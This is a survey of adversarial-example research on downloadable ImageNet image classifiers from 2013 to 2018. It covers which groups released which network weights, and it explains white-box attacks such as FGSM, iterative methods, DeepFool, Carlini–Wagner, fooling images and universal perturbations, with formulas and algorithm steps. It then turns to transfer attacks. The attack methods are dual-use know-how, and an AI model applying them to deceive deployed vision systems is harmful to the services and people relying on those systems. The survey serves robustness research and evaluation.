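# Adversarial examples and transfer attacks on downloadable ImageNet classifiers, 2013 to 2018

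## The classifiers anyone could download, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. With images, it is usually made by slightly changing a photograph that the model labels correctly, often too slightly for a person to see. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), Google's GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda but labelled an almost identical copy a gibbon, with high confidence.

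Between 2013 and 2018, researchers made adversarial examples for many of the leading classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rarely needed help from the people who had trained the networks, because the trained networks were free to download. The work is about robustness, which means keeping acceptable behaviour on inputs that are unusual or chosen to cause failure. Its connection to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, is less obvious.

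### The contest and its classifiers

ImageNet holds about 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 categories, according to Caffe's *Model Zoo*, a catalogue of trained networks. Most research used only the 1,000 categories of a yearly contest that began in 2010. More than fifty institutions had taken part by 2014, when Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This report uses two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the program's best guess is right, and top-5 error is the share for which the right label is not among its five best guesses.

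A classifier of this kind always outputs one of its categories, even when none fits. Warden (2015), in *How to Classify Images with TensorFlow*, pointed out that the contest has no categories for people, so a portrait tends to be labeled a seat belt or an oxygen mask, and that a badly lit picture tends to be labeled a nematode. These images are not adversarial examples, because nobody engineered them to cause the errors.

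Nearly all these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, and most were modelled on AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) describes how AlexNet works. The input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first five layers are convolutional. Each slides small filters across the picture, or across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly every patch matches each filter. Three further layers combine these results into 1,000 numbers, one per category, that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The numbers inside the filters and the later layers are called weights. They are set by training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the network.

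To train a network one needs a measure of how wrong it is. That measure is the loss, and for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct label)

An untrained network gives every label roughly the same probability, so the correct label gets about 1/1000 and the loss is about 6.9. The training guide for Caffe, a software toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a starting value of about 7. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

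During training, the software computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves the weights to reduce the loss. It computes these changes by working backwards through the layers, and the same pass can continue to the picture. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) describes a toolkit in which every layer computes the gradient with respect to both its weights and its inputs. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the picture to edit it. This gradient has one number for each of the picture's 150,528 values, and together they give the direction in which the picture must change for the loss to grow fastest. If the number for one red value is 0.01, raising that value by 2 raises the loss by only about 0.02, but adjusting the other 150,527 values as well can raise it much more.

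### Access, aim and size

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and can therefore compute this gradient, and black-box otherwise. Wiyatno and colleagues define black-box access more narrowly, as the ability to observe only the model's outputs. The wider definition is more useful here because attackers without the weights have differed widely in what else they knew. Some could query the target thousands of times, while others did not query it until the final test. These latter attackers typically compute the adversarial example on a different network, the source model, and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the example is said to transfer.

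Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while a non-targeted attack accepts any of the 999 wrong ones. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a non-targeted attack may succeed by changing the label from one terrier to another, while a targeted attack may have to change it to something as different as a fire engine. Many papers report a fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes under attack, which counts both changes equally. A fooling rate differs from an error rate because it also counts label changes on pictures the network had wrong before the attack.

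The change added to the picture is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size is the perturbation budget, which papers write as epsilon (ε). Most papers measure size in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a picture has four values and they change by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

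- L-infinity norm: the largest change, ignoring the sign, is 4.
- L2 norm: √(9 + 16 + 0 + 0) = 5.

On a full-sized picture the two can disagree sharply. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255. If an attacker shifts all 150,528 of them by 2, the L-infinity norm is only 2, but the L2 norm is about 776. If the attacker changes one value by 100 and leaves the rest alone, both norms are 100. An L-infinity budget therefore permits a faint change everywhere and forbids a strong one anywhere, whereas an L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change. (Papers that scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 will write an L-infinity budget of 8 as 0.031, which can make results look further apart than they are.)

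Neither norm measures how different two pictures look to a person. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel changes many of its values, some by a lot, but few viewers would care. Researchers used the norms because they are easy to compute and compare, and because a small enough budget guarantees that the picture looks the same.

### Spam filters and malware came first

People had been attacking classifiers for about a decade before this work. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the sender looks for the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter and the filter's designer tries to anticipate them. Wiyatno and colleagues credit Ling Huang and colleagues with an influential classification of such attacks, accompanied by a case study of the spam filter SpamBayes. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used the gradients of trained classifiers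 to disguise malicious PDF files, and also applied the method to images of handwritten digits.

Earlier work had already considered adversaries and used gradients. At the end of 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks, then the best image classifiers, would fail on altered photographs that looked unchanged. A spammer has to alter words that anyone can read, whereas changes to a photograph are much easier to hide. It was also new that anyone who doubted the finding could soon download a leading network and test it.

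### Who released which weights, and on what terms

In October 2013 Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley announced the release of DeCAF, their own version of AlexNet, with all its weights. Its first guess was wrong on 42.9% of the contest's validation pictures, against 40.7% for a single copy of the original. They wanted other vision researchers to reuse the network's intermediate outputs on tasks with too few pictures to train a network from scratch. Their announcement does not mention attacks. Two months later, in *OverFeat*, Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) at New York University released a feature extractor taken from their best contest model. It was less convenient for an attacker, because software that only runs a network forwards gives predictions but no gradients. When Jia and colleagues compared six toolkits in 2014, they listed OverFeat as having a pre-trained model but neither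 open source code nor a facility for training.

Caffe, which replaced DeCAF, had everything in one package. A copy of the project's version list, *Tags*, dates version 0.1 to 9 October 2013 and the adoption of the permissive BSD licence for the code to 20 January 2014. By the time of their 2014 paper, Jia and colleagues were supplying trained reference models with it so that others didn't have to train their own. Two of these became standard targets. The Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC), which maintained Caffe, reported a top-1 accuracy of 57.4% for the reference model, CaffeNet, and 57.1% for its closer replica of AlexNet. Both were retrained with small departures from the published recipe. The entry that won in 2012 averaged seven networks, so a researcher who attacked "AlexNet" through Caffe was attacking a similar network rather than the winning entry itself.

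The weights at first came with stricter terms than the code. ImageNet gave researchers its images only for non-commercial research and education, and BVLC concluded that it had to pass the restriction on. BVLC later revised the model pages to replace the non-commercial clause with "unrestricted use", and the page for CaffeNet carried the new terms by 7 January 2015. BVLC reasoned, in a statement still on Caffe's website, that the weights contain none of the original images in whole or in part. If a copyright holder argues otherwise, Berkeley asks that people consider the release in the spirit of fair use. The change made little difference to academic work on attacks, which the old licence already allowed. By version 1.0, in April 2017, the developers had counted more than 100,000 unique downloads of the reference models (BVLC, *Releases*).

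The Caffe release candidate of 18 September 2014 introduced a standard format and the Model Zoo, a page that any user could edit, where other groups could post their own networks. The University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group became one of its main contributors. It posted a family of smaller networks, including VGG-F and VGG-M, and then the 16-layer and 19-layer networks from its 2014 contest entry, which most papers call VGG-16 and VGG-19. Karen Simonyan, posting as ksimonyan, provided the description and download link in *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers*. By 3 January 2015, users were discussing problems with loading the files. The licence terms were unclear for a while. In May 2016, one user asked why Oxford's site allowed commercial use and Simonyan's page did not, when both linked to the same file.

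GoogLeNet won the 2014 classification contest for Google, but other groups trained the first copies to circulate. Berkeley had trained a replica and bundled it with Caffe by January 2015, and a group at Princeton University trained another. Google released the successor, Inception v3, itself. Warden announced on 7 December 2015 that TensorFlow, Google's newly released toolkit, included a pre-trained network for the 1,000 categories. The post does not give the network's name, but Shlens (2016), in *Train your own image classifier with Inception in TensorFlow*, looked back on the release three months later and illustrated it with a diagram of Inception-v3. Inception v3 had a top-5 error of 5.6%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had trained for the task.

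Microsoft's ResNets, which had won the 2015 contest, followed within weeks. A post to Caffe's mailing list on 4 February 2016 announced that versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers were available (He, *Deep ResNets pre-trained models released on Caffe*, 2016). The repository (He, *Deep Residual Networks*, 2016) was three days old and carried the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

The table compares these releases. The error for Inception v3 is Google's own figure. The others come from *Pretrained models*, the download page of another toolkit, MatConvNet, which tested each network on one central crop of every picture. This gives higher errors than the groups' own papers, which often averaged over several crops or sizes.

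| Network | Released by | Weights available | Terms | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, AlexNet replica | Berkeley | 2014 | Non-commercial, then unrestricted by January 2015 | 19.7%, 19.6% |
| VGG-16, VGG-19 | Oxford | By January 2015 | Creative Commons Attribution on Oxford's site | 9.9%, 9.9% |
| GoogLeNet replica | Berkeley; also Princeton | By January 2015 (Berkeley) | Unrestricted (Berkeley) | 12.9% (Princeton) |
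| Inception v3 | Google | December 2015 | Free download for TensorFlow | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | Microsoft | February 2016 | MIT licence | 7.7%, 6.7% |

Collections of models then became the main source of networks, and a user could get one by typing a single line. Keras, a toolkit by François Chollet, acquired a repository of ImageNet models on 3 August 2016, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms (2016). When a user named a network in the code, its weights downloaded automatically. At the end of that month, Alemi (2016) released Inception-ResNet-v2 in *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow*, days after Google had published pre-trained Inception, VGG and ResNet weights for TensorFlow. PyTorch added downloadable models to its image package in version 0.1.6, in April 2017. The announcement lists ResNet, AlexNet and VGG, but an early package page, PyTorch's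 *image and video datasets and models for torch deep learning*, lists pre-trained weights only for the ResNets, AlexNet and the small network SqueezeNet, so VGG may have come later.

Many of these downloads are the same network packaged for different toolkits. According to the Keras readme, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Trained image classification models for Keras*, the ResNet-50 weights come from He's release and the VGG weights from Oxford's. MatConvNet describes its imported models as equivalent to the originals up to numerical precision. An attack computed on VGG-16 in one toolkit is therefore still a white-box attack on VGG-16 in another, if both prepare the image in the same way. MatConvNet warns that even small differences in resizing or cropping can affect results.

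Two networks can share a name and a design and still have different weights. Berkeley and Princeton each trained GoogLeNet from scratch, for example, and the Keras developers trained their own Inception v3. If an adversarial example made for one version of a network also fools another, it has transferred.

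## Attacks computed with the network's weights in hand

An attacker who has downloaded the target's weights can compute the gradient for any picture and test every attempt on the target. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers published five attacks that use this access and that later papers still run or compare against. Some look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Others limit the size of the perturbation and try to disrupt the classification as much as possible within that limit. The attacks range from needing one gradient per picture to needing many thousands.

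### A search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. They took a picture x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to label(x + r) = l and every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The range condition keeps every pixel value within the limits of a valid image. It is the "box" in box-constrained L-BFGS, the method's usual name.

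Solving this exactly is hard. One difficulty is that the label either is l or isn't, so a failed attempt gives no hint of which way to go next. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for l, which falls smoothly as the network's probability for l rises:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The attack uses L-BFGS for the minimisation, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates how the loss curves from recent gradients. The constant c sets the penalty for large perturbations. If c is too high, the picture changes too little for the network to classify it as l, and if c is too low, the picture changes more than necessary. The attacker runs the search with several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. A smaller one may exist, because the loss of a neural network has many local minima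 and the search settles in one of them.

On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065. Distortion here is the square root of the average squared change in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, so a typical value moved by about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The network labelled every altered picture in the published figure "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the examples at random and discarded none afterwards. They also report that the search succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network.

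Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Pictures that cause errors therefore lie close to ordinary ones, but in directions that random noise seldom takes.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that the search took more than 50 seconds for one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The paper gives no figure for ImageNet but describes the method as too slow for large data sets.

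### One step along the signs of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

adversarial picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label with respect to the pixel values and keeps only the sign of each component. The attacker then raises each pixel value by ε where the sign is positive and lowers it by ε where the sign is negative. This uses the full L-infinity budget at every value. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, no other perturbation within that budget could raise it more. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

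A linear model shows how such faint changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a picture by a weight and sums the results. The weights all have the same size m, but some are positive and some are negative. Let ε be 0.007.

- Changing one value by ε moves the output by 0.007m.
- Changing every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the output by 0.007 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,054m.
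- Changing every value by ε in a random direction typically moves the output by 0.007 × √150,528 × m, or about 2.7m, because most of the contributions cancel.

Changing every value by ε gives the same L-infinity and L2 norms whether the signs are aligned or random, but aligned signs move the output 388 times as far as random ones. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture and is only 28 for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels. A deep network is not a linear model, but the attack only requires it to behave like one over a distance of ε.

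This method produced the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon. For that image, ε was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit picture can record. The panda was a demonstration on one photograph, and Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on smaller data sets. With ε at 0.25, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε at 0.1, a network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15%.

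Those perturbations are large. A change of a quarter of the range between black and white is plainly visible, and Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits. Their results therefore do not show how often one faint step would fool an ImageNet classifier.

### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, answered that question, and also improved the attack. The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture. After a long step it may point somewhere else. Their basic iterative method therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

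next picture = clip(current picture + α · sign(gradient at the current picture))

They set α to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, so each step moves every value by one brightness level. Clipping undoes any change beyond the budget. If a value starts at 100 and the budget is 16, it can rise and fall as the gradient changes but must stay between 84 and 116. They used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps, so a budget of 16 takes 20 steps, each with its own gradient.

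Kurakin and colleagues also wrote a targeted version to avoid swaps between similar breeds of dog, which they called uninteresting mistakes. It picks the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original picture, and changes the picture in steps that lower the loss for that label.

They ran all three attacks on a pre-trained Inception v3, using all 50,000 validation pictures and budgets from 2 to 128. The fast gradient sign method halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget. Raising the budget had almost no further effect until 32, and accuracy approached zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method did more damage at every budget below 48. The least-likely-label attack made the network misclassify most pictures at fairly small budgets, although it had the harder goal.

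A single step, which takes little computation, halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a leading network. A researcher who tested only with that step would have thought the network much more robust than it was.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

Attacks with a fixed budget measure how much damage a perturbation of a given size can do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead wanted to measure how far an image is from the nearest wrong label. Their algorithm, DeepFool, looks for the smallest L2 perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues had, but accepts any wrong label.

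For a linear classifier with two labels there is an exact answer. Such a classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and decides by whether the score is positive or negative, so the boundary between the labels is a flat surface where the score is 0. The shortest way there is straight across:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

For a two-value input x = (3, 4), with weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and ‖w‖² is 25. The perturbation is −(20/25)w, or (−2.4, −3.2). It has an L2 norm of 4 and brings the score to 0.

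A deep network has curved boundaries and, on ImageNet, 999 rival labels. DeepFool handles both by repeated approximation:

1. Compute how the score of each rival label compares with that of the current label, and the gradient of the difference.
2. Treat every boundary as flat, and use the formula to estimate the distance to each.
3. Move to the nearest one.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new position.

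The procedure usually finished in fewer than three rounds. It tends to stop right on a boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across it. The result is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible perturbation, because each round moves the image toward the boundary estimated to be nearest to its current position.

"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" reports perturbation size as a share of the picture's L2 norm. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27% on Berkeley's CaffeNet weights and 0.19% on a pre-trained GoogLeNet, while the fast gradient sign method needed 3.5% and 4.7%. The fast gradient sign method was about ten times faster, taking 50 milliseconds per picture on CaffeNet against 510 for DeepFool.

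The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool over the fast method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for the fast method across the whole data set, just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the pictures, so many pictures were changed more than necessary. They also measured perturbations in the L2 norm, which the fast method is not designed to minimize. When they compared the two methods in the L-infinity norm, on digits and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times smaller. DeepFool's advantage over the L-BFGS search was mainly speed. For one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations were nearly the same size, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds and the search took more than 50.

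### Carlini and Wagner's slower attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the slow, targeted search and rebuilt its parts. They wanted an attack strong enough to test defences with. Their L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and f measures how far the target label is from winning:

f = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target, 0)

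The scores are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Once the target has the highest score, f is zero and only the perturbation is left to reduce.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f. The ordinary loss, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, performed worst, producing perturbations about three times as large as the best candidate did. This happened because a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes near the original picture. In their measurements, the average gradient of this loss was about one-millionth there and one-half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search reaches the target label without keeping the change small.

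The attack also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. It edits a new variable w rather than the pixel itself, and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the optimiser can change w freely without pushing the pixel out of range.

Carlini and Wagner's attack takes a lot of computation. To choose c, they tried 20 values in a binary search and ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each, so a single picture could require 200,000 gradients. Most runs came close to their final result within 1,000 steps. They reported that the attack was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but no run took more than a few minutes, which is no obstacle to a real attacker.

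Two variants measure the size of the change differently. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time it succeeds. The L0 version counts the pixels changed. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, then repeatedly excludes those that contribute least.

The test on ImageNet used a pre-trained Inception v3 and 1,000 images the model had classified correctly. The table gives the average L-infinity norm of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets. The norm is on a scale from 0 to 1, where one brightness level is about 0.004.

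| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | None (0%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

The extra computation did not help non-targeted attacks in this norm. The fast method does better here than in the test by Kurakin and colleagues because Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest successful ε separately for each picture. When the attacker wants a particular label, a single step almost never produces it, but repeating the step usually does.

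Carlini and Wagner write that changing only the lowest bit of each value, which is one brightness level, is enough to obtain any desired label. Their average changes are slightly larger, at about one and a half levels for a random target label and two and a half for the least likely one, but no viewer would notice those either.

In the L2 norm the new attack was better even without a target, with an average perturbation of 0.32 against 0.91 for DeepFool. An L2 norm of 0.32 is equivalent to changing only about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 values by one brightness level each. A perturbation this small may disappear when someone saves the picture, because the optimiser works with fractions and a picture file stores whole brightness levels. Most earlier work had ignored this problem, but Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before counting it as a success.

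### Unrecognisable pictures with confident labels

All five methods start from a photograph and try to stay close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched without a starting photograph for images that resemble nothing, yet that the network labels with near certainty. They called these fooling images. Their target was the AlexNet replica that came with Caffe.

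Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best picture found so far for each of the 1,000 labels. In every round it copies a picture from the collection, changes the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the copy gets a higher probability for any label than the picture currently kept for that label, it replaces that picture. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, so it is a black-box attack by the definition used here, although they ran it on a network they had downloaded. They also made fooling images by following the gradient upwards from a nearly blank picture until the network's confidence reached 99.99%.

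The results of evolution depended on how the algorithm represented a picture. When it mutated each pixel separately, the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence across the labels was 21.59%, though 45 labels had reached 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence reached 88.11%, about the same as the classifier's confidence on natural photographs.

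Some of these patterns make sense once one knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Evolution had found features that separate one label from the other 999, and the rest of the object wasn't needed. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of a pattern's repeated elements, the confidence often dropped slightly, which suggests that the repetition had raised it. They entered the pictures in a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

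It is less clear what kind of error this is. Any single label for static would be wrong, as it was for the portrait labelled a seat belt. The notable result is the network's high confidence in one label, because it could have spread that confidence over many. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a network divides up the space of possible pictures, and that the region assigned to a label can be far larger than the part of it that photographs occupy. A picture deep inside the region would then get a confident label however little it resembled the training examples.

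"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tested a defense, which was to train a new network with a 1,001st category for fooling images. Median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same defense failed on handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments with PyTorch's downloadable networks. On AlexNet they obtained medians of 25.89% for separate pixels and 90.81% for generated patterns, close to the original figures. They also tested two newer networks with separate pixels and the original settings. ResNet-50 reached 28.67%. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was the newest of the three networks and the easiest to fool with separate pixels, reaching 95.08%.

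An even cruder attack worked on all of them. It starts from a black picture, repeatedly sets one colour value of a randomly chosen pixel to a random level, and keeps each change that raises the target class's probability. On ResNet-50 it reached a median confidence of 98.02% after changing 1.25% of the pixels. Retraining helped less than in 2014, possibly because Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a new one. Generated patterns still reached 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet.

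### One perturbation for most pictures

The attacks on photographs described so far compute a fresh perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation could change the labels of most photographs, including ones that the attacker has never seen. They built it from 10,000 training pictures, ten for each label on average:

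1. Start with an empty perturbation v.
2. Add v to the next picture. If the network's label changes, go on to the following picture.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes this picture over a boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not. With an L-infinity budget of 10, this means cutting every value back to between −10 and 10.
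5. After all the pictures, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it is high enough, and otherwise go through the pictures again.

The costly part happens once. To attack a new photograph, the attacker only has to add v to it.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports attacks on six networks with an L2 budget of 2,000 and, separately, an L-infinity budget of 10. Each budget is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average picture. That is about 15 times what DeepFool needed on CaffeNet with a perturbation tailored to each picture, so the universal perturbation is much larger, but it is still hard to see.

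In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) computed a perturbation from the network's weights instead of from pictures. They fed a random perturbation into the network by itself and adjusted it to make the filters in all the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. When added to a photograph, such a perturbation overwhelms the responses that the photograph would have produced. The procedure still used a small set of held-out pictures, because one of its two stopping criteria was the fooling rate on them.

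Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, by contrast made the network harder to fool while computing the perturbation. Before each update, they slightly adjusted a copy of the network and the pictures to make the correct answers easier to reach, then improved the perturbation against the adjusted network and pictures. The table gives the fooling rates of all three methods on the 50,000 validation pictures.

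| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, L2 budget 2,000 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, L-infinity budget 10 | Mopuri and Garg, L-infinity budget 10 | Zhang and colleagues, L-infinity budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 80.9% | 97.2% (AlexNet) |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 81.6% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 47.1% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
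| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 56.4% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | – | 92.9% |

Random noise with the same L2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. Higher accuracy offered little protection. ResNet-152, the most accurate network in the table, did worse than GoogLeNet. In 2016 the two VGG networks appeared the most robust to perturbations limited in L-infinity norm, but by 2025 they were the weakest, so the earlier ranking depended more on the attack than on the networks.

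Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the attack made GoogLeNet assign pictures from many categories to a few dominant labels, so these fooling rates don't come only from swaps between similar breeds. A perturbation built from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per category, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new photographs.

Going through the training pictures in a different order produced a different perturbation, with little overlap between any two. This makes it harder to defend a network by learning the pattern and filtering it out. When the researchers fine-tuned VGG-F on pictures carrying ten such perturbations, a newly computed one had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of fine-tuning, the rate was 80.0%.

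### What success and failure prove

A successful white-box attack is unusually solid evidence because anyone with the same weights can run the altered picture and see the wrong label. It proves that the network errs within a known distance of the original picture, and so puts an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that would cause an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on combining attacks, likewise treats every distance that an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum.

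A lower limit is much harder to establish, since it requires a proof that covers every possible perturbation up to a given size. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that all attempts at such proofs had relied on approximations. A network's published "robustness" therefore depended partly on the attack used to measure it. Inception v3's average L2 figure fell from 0.91 to 0.32 because a more thorough search found smaller perturbations, not because the network had become more fragile.

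A failed attack is weak evidence that a network has no adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner's main example was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It made the network so confident that many of its gradients were too small for 32-bit numbers and rounded to zero. The earlier attacks stalled because they relied on those gradients to decide how to change the picture. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks found an adversarial example for every picture, with perturbations of about the usual size.

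The way an attack is programmed can also hide a network's weaknesses. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. They scored each implementation against the best result from any of them, so 100% means no other attack did better at any perturbation budget. Their four ImageNet networks were an undefended ResNet-50 and three trained to resist attack.

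The iterated method of 2016 still performed very well. One version scored 98% on ImageNet in the L-infinity norm, about a point behind the winner. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 and DeepFool at most 40.6% in the L2 norm, each among the five worst attacks in its class. But versions of the same attack could differ just as widely. On ImageNet, a modern attack called APGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its inventors' own code, which used a different loss by default. A defender who used the weaker version would have overestimated the network's robustness.

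White-box success also does not establish how dangerous adversarial examples are in practice, because the attacker in these experiments has the weights and can set every pixel of the input exactly. Someone attacking a company's service or a camera usually can do neither, and depends on transfer or on perturbations that survive printing and photography. Random noise has little effect, so the existence of adversarial examples does not imply that a network will often encounter them by accident.

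### The same networks as test beds

Recent papers still use the old targets. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests a defence on PyTorch's pre-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. It attacks them with the fast gradient sign method, the iterated form of that method, the closely related projected gradient descent, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Almost for Free* (2026), which makes adversarial examples with simple image filters, uses VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) adds four vision transformers to its benchmark but computes its attacks on ResNet-50 by default. Its L-infinity budget is 16, the limit Kurakin and colleagues settled on in 2016 because people perceive a perturbation of that size as slight noise at most.

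Researchers can compare attacks across a decade if the targets stay the same. Zhang and colleagues could compare their fooling rates with those of 2016 because both used the same network designs, validation images and limit on perturbation size. Such comparisons still need care, because the 93.3% that Zhang and colleagues list for the original method on AlexNet is the figure Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for CaffeNet.

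## Attacks that carry over from one downloaded network to another

An attacker without the target's weights can craft adversarial examples on a downloaded model, and these may also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a relatively large share of adversarial examples transfer between networks in this way. But they measured transfer only on handwritten digits, and the rates between some of their networks were low. The first thorough measurements on ImageNet came in 2016.

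### The evidence from handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained six small classifiers on handwritten digits. For each one they computed perturbations just large enough to bring its accuracy to zero, then gave the altered digits to the other five. The error rates ran from 2% to 87.1%, and the three highest were all between linear models. Two of the classifiers were neural networks that differed only in hidden-layer width. Digits altered for the narrower network fooled the wider one 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 20.3%. Random noise larger than either perturbation caused no errors in these two networks, so the size of the perturbations doesn't explain the transfer, but the rates were too low for an attacker to rely on.

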